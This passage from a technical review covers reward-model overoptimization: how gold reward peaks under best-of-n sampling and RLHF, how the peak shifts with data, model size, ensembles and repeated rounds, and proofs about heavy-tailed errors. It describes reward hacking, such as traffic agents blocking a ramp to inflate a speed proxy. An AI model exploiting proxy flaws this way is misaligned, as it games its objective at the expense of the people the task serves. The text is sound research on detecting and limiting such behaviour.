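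The formulas describe an average over many prompts, and the best stopping point for a single prompt may be quite different. On the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, a developer who stopped at n = 147 because the average peaked there would get the answer "a tornado" instead of "a sponge". Some of the zigzag in that riddle's gold scores is due to chance, because the scores come from a single set of samples. The expected score for one prompt would be smoother, but it could still peak far from the average peak, or more than once.

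Groups of prompts can also peak at different points. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a vision-language model to pick the best of n generated images. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32, the largest number tested on the full set. For one group, accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 percentage points lower at n = 32, while for the hard prompts it rose until about n = 120 and then leveled off. A limit based on the overall curve would be slightly too high for the first group and too low for the hard prompts. Gui and colleagues point out that averaging an easy group that peaks early with a hard group that peaks late can produce a curve with several turning points, which neither fitted equation allows.

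The mix of models that wrote the responses can matter even more than the mix of prompts. Gui and colleagues also examined a public collection of programming answers, with 32 responses per problem. When the reward model Eurus-RM-7B ranked the answers, accuracy fell between its peak and n = 32 by 1 percentage point for Llama 3 8B and by 18 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The pooled curve, which also included two other models, peaked at n = 2 and fell by 6 points. Averaging over reward models also hides differences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), some of the reward models behind a single averaged curve led to overoptimization and others did not.

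### When the equations fail

All the percentages in the table assume a smooth curve with the fitted shape, but some measured curves don't match that assumption. In the same programming data, best-of-32 with the reward model InternLM2-7B was correct 17 percentage points less often than a randomly chosen response. Accuracy was highest at n = 1, so there was no rise to fit, and a limit on n borrowed from a better reward model would have lowered accuracy substantially. Reinforcement learning on code can also collapse abruptly, and then even a small overshoot may greatly reduce true reward.

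Gui and colleagues proved that a best-of-n curve measured up to a given n, however smooth, cannot rule out a later fall, because a rare flaw has almost no effect until the search is large enough to find it. Suppose a reward model is reliable except on the 0.001% of responses that it scores highest, all of which are wrong. At n = 100, the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few experiments could detect. At n = 100,000, about 63% of searches find at least one of these responses and return a wrong answer.

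## Whether the peak moves with data, model size, algorithm and repeated training

A developer who has measured a peak once will want to reuse it after collecting more preference data, moving to a larger model or starting another round of training. The further such a change moves the peak, the riskier this is. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked later with larger proxies and at almost the same KL distance for two policy sizes, but found no clean trend with the amount of data. Later studies have re-examined the effect of data and tested other algorithms, repeated training and combinations of reward models.

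### More preference data

Aouad and colleagues studied how a limit on KL distance should grow with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding, and used a Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters made 300,000 pairwise comparisons of the responses. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, up to n = 8,192, a KL distance of about 8 nats.

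Their predictions came from a simplified mathematical model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each prompt makes a random subset of the responses relevant. The average true reward of any policy then exceeds that of the reference policy by at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K is the limit on KL distance in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The probability p represents how much a comparison made for one prompt helps with another, and a developer cannot measure it directly.

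The formula takes the lower of two upper limits, the first of which comes from the KL distance. The reference policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory limits how much an average can rise when the distribution moves by K nats. Here, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

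The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data ceiling is 3.26, and it matters only if the policy's KL limit is at least 5.3 nats. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.90 and the KL limit must be at least 7.6 nats for it to matter. Ten times as much data therefore raises the greatest possible gain by only 20%.

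Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM). If it grows more slowly, the policy misses reward that the data could support, and if it grows faster, the extra distance brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, KL distance is roughly log n − 1, so following this advice means raising n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formula is much less useful for choosing the limit in the first place. Aouad and colleagues also proved that some combination of dataset, proxy and policy achieves a gain of the same form, up to a constant factor, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Even if p is known to be 0.01, with 100,000 comparisons these two expressions are 1.5 and 7.6 nats, which correspond to an n of about 11 and about 5,400.

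There is also no peak in the theory. In the proof, the proxy score of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Average true reward therefore equals average proxy reward for any policy that chooses using those comparisons. A looser KL limit only adds policies to choose from, so the highest achievable proxy reward and the true reward that comes with it can't fall. Both rise and then level off. The warning about overoptimization comes from earlier experiments, such as those by Gao and colleagues, not from the theorem.

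The proof and the experiment also use different kinds of data. The proof's dataset compares every pair within a small group of responses, which reveals how the whole group ranks. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison. In the simplified model, one can learn from such data only that a response beat one other, which puts its expected reward 0.56σ above average, so the gain can't exceed 0.56σ however much data there is. Real proxies do better with more data, presumably because a neural network can generalize from one response to similar ones, which the simplified model leaves out.

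### How well the data law fits

For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward at any tested n, then fitted a + b√(log M) to these peak heights. With the smallest proxy, this equation explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data, compared with 57% for a straight line in M and 80% for one in √M. This is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns to data.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. An equation with plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root equation. The number of comparisons doubles about nine times between 600 and 300,000. If peak height follows log M, each doubling contributes 11% of the total rise. If it follows √(log M), the first doubling contributes 13% and the last 10%, which is hard to distinguish from a constant 11%. For the two larger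 proxies, the tests favored the square root when the labels were clean.

Noisy labels made the fit worse. The researchers simulated inconsistent human judges by choosing each label at random, with odds that depended on the gap in gold reward, which changed about a third of the labels. The equation then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. Plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Human labels are noisy, so these fits are probably more relevant to a developer.

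The main limitation is that Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of the peak, so their experiment doesn't test their advice about K. They also increased the data by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gain may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts could see a different curve.

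The law did hold for a second method of optimization, which gives more weight to sampled responses with higher proxy scores. This weighting approximates the best policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could reach. But the researchers did not train any policies, and real training may not reach that best policy.

### Training directly on preferences

Methods without a separate reward model train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested three of them: direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). For each pair, all three calculate

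x = β · (log ratio of the preferred response − log ratio of the rejected response),

where the log ratios are the ones used to calculate KL distance. Training minimizes a loss that depends on x.

| Method | Loss | Effect of raising x beyond 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−x) | The loss keeps falling |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | The loss rises |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | The loss stays at zero |

With a smaller β, the probabilities must change more to reach the same x, so the policy can move further from the reference policy.

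The researchers trained open research models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. For all three methods, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries rose and then fell as KL distance increased. With the looser settings of β, the policy often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The pattern also appeared with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses.

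Model size and algorithm both affected the decline. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. IPO generally kept the policy closer to its starting point, and with the largest model IPO produced little or no decline. That fits the table, since only IPO's loss penalizes a policy for overshooting. The researchers measured each preference rate on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the peak locations are approximate.

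Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy left the peak nearly unchanged, but they kept the proxy fixed, which may explain the apparent conflict with the effect of model size. In a direct method, the policy's own log ratios serve as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, which would be expected to delay the peak.

Measurements from training gave little warning of the decline. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly was related to GPT-4's preferences. One reason is that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose the data contain two responses, and each beats the other once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The policy can split its probability evenly between them, or give nearly all of it to a third response that never appears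 in the data. The loss is the same in both cases, even though the third response may be terrible.

Training on fresh responses does not prevent the decline if the judge stays the same. Raychev and colleagues used an online version of DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and a fixed judge picks the better story in each pair. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge had learned to reason before giving a verdict. The policy peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by step 460. That gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's stories about 85% of the time.

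An off-the-shelf version of the same judge produced a lower peak, but its policy was at 542 points at step 460. The trained judge was better for a developer who stopped near the peak, but slightly worse for one who kept training. Comparing proxies after a fixed number of steps can therefore favor the one with the lower peak.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

A developer can also stop periodically, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning equation to predict how much this would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. A round that covers d/k adds a gold reward of

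(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)).

Adding up k rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain over a single round covering the same distance is b·d·log k. This gain does not depend on a, so in this formula repeated rounds reduce the later decline without improving the initial rate of progress.

In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, splitting the peak distance of 2.72 into two rounds raises the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Setting the slope of the new equation to zero shows that k rounds also move the peak to k times its original distance and k times its original height. Two rounds would therefore peak at d = 5.44, with a gold reward of 2.72, and the KL distance at the peak would rise from 7.4 to 29.6 nats.

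This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. It can also hold only up to some number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. Otherwise, dividing a fixed distance into ever more rounds would produce unlimited gold reward, because the equation's slope is infinite at zero and each round restarts from there.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds.

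Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at those distances when each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth in every setup. At large KL distances, the distributions of proxy and gold scores increasingly differed, even where their averages were close.

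Part of this improvement came from having more data. The best results came from training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, so the fourth proxy had four times as many as the first. But when Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on only the newest comparisons, which kept the amount constant, the fourth round was still much better than the first. Comparisons of the current policy's responses therefore seem to help even without adding to the amount of data, probably because they cover the kinds of response that the old proxy scored inaccurately.

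The most reliable approach was to return to the original policy at the start of every round, whereas in the formula each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which left little to learn from in later rounds.

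This result counts against the assumption that a and b stay constant, but it isn't a clean test of the formula, because every round ran for the full 6,000 steps and each later round therefore started from a policy that was already overoptimized. A developer who stopped each round near its peak might do better. Knowing where the peak is may therefore matter more with repeated training, at least for developers who don't want to restart from the original policy each round.

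A limit measured in the first round would probably be too strict for later rounds, because the collapse at large distances disappeared. Wolf and colleagues did not report how far the peak itself moved, so their results don't support multiplying the distance by the number of rounds.

### Combining reward models

Another way to delay the peak is to score each response with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tested three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores.

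The differences matter when one reward model makes a large mistake. Suppose four reward models give a response 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.8. The first response has the higher average, 2 to 1.8, but the lower minimum, 1 to 1.8. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts it behind, 0 to 1.8.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In the main best-of-n test, the reward models had 44 million parameters each, and n ran up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. When the researchers used the lowest score across the reward models, or penalized variance among their scores, gold reward did not decline in this range, even with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately reversed. When they used the plain average, gold reward declined if the labels were noisy. For the two cautious methods, the peak either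 disappeared or moved beyond n = 12,500, and the experiment can't show which.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to keep the gold reward from declining, and a penalty that large substantially reduced the final gold reward.

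Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward did best. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all its members made similar mistakes.

Adding reward models to an ensemble helps less and less because averaging cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward, even if that average is biased. Ensembles can therefore postpone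 a decline in true reward that comes from the models' separate errors, but a shared flaw can still produce a peak, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues called herding.

Recent work has tried to remove shared flaws by changing how a single reward model represents quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from non-negative factors and push most of their weights toward zero so that incidental features count for less. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 for a standard reward model to 0.12. In best-of-n tests, the standard model led to reward hacking as KL distance grew, while the new model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward. These results are encouraging, but length bias is well known, and a reward model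 could still share less obvious flaws with its gold model.

A more accurate proxy does not always produce a better policy. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately, at every size tested. Yet the immediate judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the cause of this difference is unclear. Partly trained versions of a reasoning judge sometimes produced better policies than the fully trained version, even though the fully trained version was more accurate. Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy, but the benefit was less consistent for judges that reasoned.

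### More capable policies

Experiments outside language modeling suggest that the peak, which barely moved between two policy sizes, may move more over a wider range of sizes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control traffic, set social distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, give insulin to a simulated patient, and play an Atari game. They wrote a true reward for each task and, across the four tasks, nine slightly wrong versions to use as proxies. The largest agent network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

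For five of the nine proxies, larger agents got lower true reward. In four of these, true reward dropped suddenly once the agents passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the true goal was to shorten commutes, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller agents learned to merge their car onto the highway with little disruption, while larger agents learned to stop it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the people waiting on the ramp had much longer commutes.

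Pan and colleagues also changed what the agents could do while keeping model size fixed. When traffic agents could control acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed about the same, so a limit on proxy reward would not have caught the drop. In the Atari game, the true reward peaked in the usual way, with more training raising both rewards at first and later lowering the true one.

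These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because the two experiments changed different things. Pan and colleagues mostly compared agents at the end of training and did not measure KL distance. A sudden drop in true reward between one size and the next shows that larger agents can find a strategy that smaller ones can't. Both of Gao and colleagues' language models could probably produce responses that exploited the proxy from the start, so the larger one had no new exploit to find.

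The type of proxy may also matter. A handwritten formula such as average speed can have one large loophole, while a learned reward model probably has many small errors that a policy exploits gradually. With four of the nine proxies, true reward did not decline as agents got larger. In the Atari game, for example, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, so they did well on both rewards.

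A peak measured on a small model is a reasonable guide for a larger one only if the larger model can't do anything new that the proxy would reward. The small model's peak is probably most misleading for agents that take many actions, since they have more strategies available than a model that writes a single answer.

### Comparing peaks across studies

Moving to a new task usually changes the prompts, the proxy and the data at once. True reward has risen and then fallen in experiments on summaries, stories and general instructions, but none of these experiments measured the peak on one task and tested it as a limit on another. Comparing the published KL distances is a poor substitute for that test, because researchers don't always calculate them the same way.

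The ensemble study, for example, estimated KL distance in reinforcement learning as half the average squared log ratio, because the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative. This estimate is close to the true KL distance when the policy has barely moved, but the two diverge as it moves further. An average square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the true KL distance can't exceed the square root of twice the reported value. If the researchers applied the formula to whole responses, as written, a reported distance of 150 nats corresponds to a true distance of at most about 17. A developer who used the reported value as a limit on the true KL distance could train far past the peak.

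The table lists what each change did to the peak in the experiments so far.

| Change | Location of the peak | Height of the peak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | No fitted law | Rises roughly with √(log M) or log M | Aouad and colleagues |
| Larger proxy, same policy | Later | Higher | Gao and colleagues |
| Larger policy, same proxy | Almost the same KL distance, but more training steps | Smaller gain from a higher starting point | Gao and colleagues, two sizes |
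| Reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n | Much larger KL distance | Higher | Gao and colleagues |
| Larger model, trained directly on preferences | Decline starts later or disappears | Higher | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* |
| New proxy each round, restarting from the original policy | Not reported, but less decline at large distances | Higher, leveling off after about three rounds | Wolf and colleagues |
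| Five reward models, combined cautiously | Beyond n = 12,500 or absent under best-of-n | Higher final gold reward | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* |
| Agent able to find a new exploit | Not measured as a KL distance | True reward can drop suddenly | Pan and colleagues |

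## Proofs about when a peak exists

Both fitted curves always peak and then fall, but some measured curves keep rising and others fall from the start. Several groups have proved which kinds of proxy error make true reward peak. Most of their results concern best-of-n sampling, where the effect of n on the distribution of responses is known exactly.

### Errors that are only noise

Noise alone does not make true reward peak if it is independent of true reward and both are normally distributed. In that case, Gao and colleagues proved, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

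μ + (s − μ − m) · V/(V + W),

where μ is the average true reward, m is the average error, V is the variance of true reward and W is the variance of the error. This is a straight line that always slopes upward.

For example, let both averages be zero, with V = 1 and W = 3, so that on average a quarter of any proxy score is true reward. The best of 16 responses then has an average proxy score of 3.53 and an average true reward of 0.88. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 6.48 and 1.62. The average true reward keeps rising with more responses, but doubling it from 1.62 would take more than 10 billion.

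Gui and colleagues extended this result to any bounded true reward, provided the error is independent and its density is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of the density never curves upward. The normal distribution has this property, as does the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Conversely, they proved that if the error's density is not log-concave, expected true reward falls over part of the range of scores for some true reward with just two possible values.

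The error also has to be independent of quality; averaging zero isn't enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 for the mediocre responses in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet expected true reward falls from 0.88 at a proxy score of 2 to 0.45 at 3 and 0.29 at 4. Excellent responses are so rare that a score of 4 almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error.

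As the score increases, expected true reward in this example slowly rises back toward 1, the top of the mediocre range, because a slightly better response needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches 0 instead, but their point still holds because expected true reward would rise without limit if the error were independent and normal.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about answers that are either right or wrong. Even if the scores of both groups are normally distributed, true reward can fall when the scores of wrong answers vary much more than those of right answers. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the proxy's error was normally distributed but largest for the worst responses. True reward peaked and then fell in four of six settings, and in the worst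 case it ended below that of a randomly chosen response. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Whether there can be more than one peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that would guarantee that a developer who finds a peak hasn't missed a higher one further along. It states that under best-of-n sampling, average true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or has exactly one turning point. The only conditions on the true reward are that it is bounded and never negative.

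They then distinguish four patterns, based on how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

| Among the lowest-scoring responses, true reward | Among the highest-scoring responses, true reward | Predicted pattern as n increases |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady gain |
| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Rise, then fall |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Fall, then rise |
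| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Immediate decline |

The theorem is false as worded. Let u be a response's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its true reward is

1 + sin(log(−log u)).

This is always between 0 and 2, so it meets the conditions. For the winner of n draws, −log u has an exponential distribution with an average of 1/n. Increasing n therefore shifts log(−log u) down by log n without changing the shape of its distribution. Averaging over that distribution shrinks the sine wave but doesn't remove it, and the average true reward of best-of-n is

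1 − 0.52 sin(log n + 0.30).

It starts at 0.85 for n = 1, drops to 0.48 at n = 4, climbs to 1.52 at n = 82, returns to 0.48 near n = 1,900, and keeps oscillating forever. A more detailed statement of the theorem, in the appendix of the June 2025 version, adds only the condition that the true reward is not zero everywhere, which does not exclude this example.

The gap is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues use the standard result that if a fixed function changes sign once, its average under best-of-n changes sign at most once as n increases. But their function depends on n. It changes sign once for each n, but this doesn't limit how often its average changes sign as n varies.

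A stronger condition rules out multiple peaks. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile u. Gui and colleagues proved that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q, so if Q rises and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

After n draws, one more changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The probability that the current winner is below percentile u and the new draw is above it is uⁿ(1 − u). The expected gain from the extra draw is the sum of the small rises and falls in Q, each weighted by this probability. As n increases, uⁿ shrinks fastest at low percentiles, so the weight shifts from the part where Q rises to the part where it falls. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger n.

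The result fits the clearest drop that Gui and colleagues measured on math problems, which occurred when the Tulu-3 reward model scored answers without access to the questions. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average answer. When the model had access to the questions, the top 1% were correct 5 points more often than average, and there was no clear drop.

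A simple formula shows how a flaw near the top of the ranking produces a peak. Suppose

Q(u) = u − 0.25u⁹⁹.

True reward rises almost in step with the percentile until about the 97th, then falls to 0.75 at the very top. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is

n/(n + 1) − 0.25n/(n + 99).

This is 0.50 at n = 1, peaks at 0.911 at n = 24, and falls to 0.86 at n = 100 and 0.77 at n = 1,000. At the peak, the winner already comes from the falling part of Q slightly more than half the time. Responses in the first few percentiles past the turn are still much better than most, so continuing to sample helps for a while.

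Adding one more term to the formula produces a second turning point. Suppose the proxy is also very good at recognizing a tiny group of outstanding responses, so that Q(u) = u − 0.25u⁹⁹ + 0.5u⁹⁹⁹⁹. Average true reward peaks at 0.912 at n = 24, falls to 0.81 near n = 630, and then rises, reaching 1.00 at n = 10,000. Q rises at both ends, so we would expect a steady gain from the table. A developer who tested values up to n = 600 would see an ordinary peak with no sign of the later rise.

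Finding the best n therefore requires evidence about the shape of Q, including at the very top of the ranking. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues built on their theorem, looks for a point where the curve is flat, so without this evidence it could settle on the wrong one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When the error is independent, the most important cause of a downturn is a heavy tail. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

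Suppose a response has a proxy score of 101, and its true reward is either 1, with an error of 100, or 0, with an error of 101. If the error has a standard normal distribution, an error of 100 is e¹⁰⁰·⁵ times as likely as one of 101, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the true reward is 1. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, its density falls roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error when the error is large. An error of 100 is then only 1.04 times as likely as one of 101, so the score provides almost no evidence about which true reward is correct.

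For bounded true rewards and independent errors, Gui and colleagues worked out where best-of-n ends up as n grows without limit:

- With normal error, average true reward approaches the highest possible value.
- With Laplace error, it levels off below that value. If half of all answers are correct and the error has a scale of 1, for example, accuracy can never exceed 73%.
- With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the average of the reference policy. If any n does better than a random draw, there must be a peak at some finite n.

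Even when a peak exists, it may occur at too large an n to matter. In the paper's simulations, which went up to n = 512, true reward clearly peaked and fell when the error had a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. That distribution is technically heavy-tailed, but its tail is so thin that the return is extremely slow.

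### Why a KL limit may not help

Kwa and colleagues asked whether limiting KL distance protects against heavy-tailed errors. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference policy.

The construction moves a little probability to responses with enormous proxy reward scores. Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability t⁻³, for any t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. Now let a policy give responses scoring above one million a total probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Those responses score 1.5 million on average, so they raise the average score by 15. The KL distance between the two policies is less than 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL distance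 could raise the average by only about 0.024 standard deviations.

True reward barely changes despite a huge rise in proxy reward, because the other 99.999% of responses are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It differs from the decline in earlier experiments, since true reward need not fall below its starting level. Limiting KL divergence to 1 nat, or even 0.001 nats, would not prevent it.

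The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they think the failure is likely when developers cap KL distance at a fixed value. Once average proxy reward is very large, an optimizer can raise it more by making the rare exploits more extreme than by keeping the other responses good, so it would tend to sacrifice their quality. This argument is informal, and they support it with a toy model rather than an experiment.

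Kwa and colleagues proved that selecting responses above a proxy threshold fails in a similar way, under somewhat stronger conditions. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently light tail, and true reward has no upper limit, this average instead rises without limit.

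One remedy is to clip the proxy reward at a maximum value, which rules out the huge scores that the construction depends on. But clipping can introduce an error where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would stop responding to very large gains and losses.

Another remedy is to replace KL distance with a measure that is more sensitive to large increases in probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of such measures. In the example above, the policy with a KL distance of less than 0.0003 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18 nats, so even a loose limit would exclude it. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps proxy reward bounded for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but this doesn't guarantee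 that true reward improves.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's responses looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed.

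They also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above Llama's average, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy, but its average score would rise by only 0.02.

This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 contains little information about responses rarer than 1 in 16,000, and reinforcement learning often goes far enough to favor such responses. The adversarial search reached more extreme responses, but it covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the proxy score, not of its error, which they could not observe without the true reward. They argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error.

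Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high. If the errors are light-tailed, the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured therefore need an explanation other than a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors are not independent of quality, so a policy that seeks out large errors may also acquire features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

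In several experiments, true reward fell below the reference policy's average, which requires the responses with the highest proxy scores to be worse than average. In the theorems about independent heavy-tailed error, true reward only returns to that average, so dependence between error and quality seems the more likely explanation. A check for heavy tails would not detect this kind of failure.

### How the best n depends on the reference policy

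*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It uses two quantities for each prompt. The first is ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. The second is coverage, which measures how well the reference policy covers the responses of a better policy used for comparison. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's responses.

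A high coverage coefficient, C, means that good responses are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy answers correctly 5% of the time, and the better policy gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, C is 20.

Suppose true reward lies between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues proved that, once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

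C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, which shrinks as n increases. The second is the risk of choosing a response that the proxy overrates. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average squared error grows by at most a factor of n, and the average error is at most ε√n.

The two terms are equal when n is

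(C · log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3).

Ignoring the logarithm, the recommended n quadruples if good responses become eight times as rare, or if the proxy's error falls to an eighth. This is a reason to expect the peak to move when a developer changes the reference policy but keeps the same proxy. Harder prompts should also need a larger n if the proxy is equally accurate on them.

The formula is much less useful for calculating an actual stopping point. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, it gives an n of about 440. If the unknown constant is 1, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.42. With ε = 0.1, n falls to about 60, but the guaranteed limit rises to 1.5, which is more than the largest possible loss.

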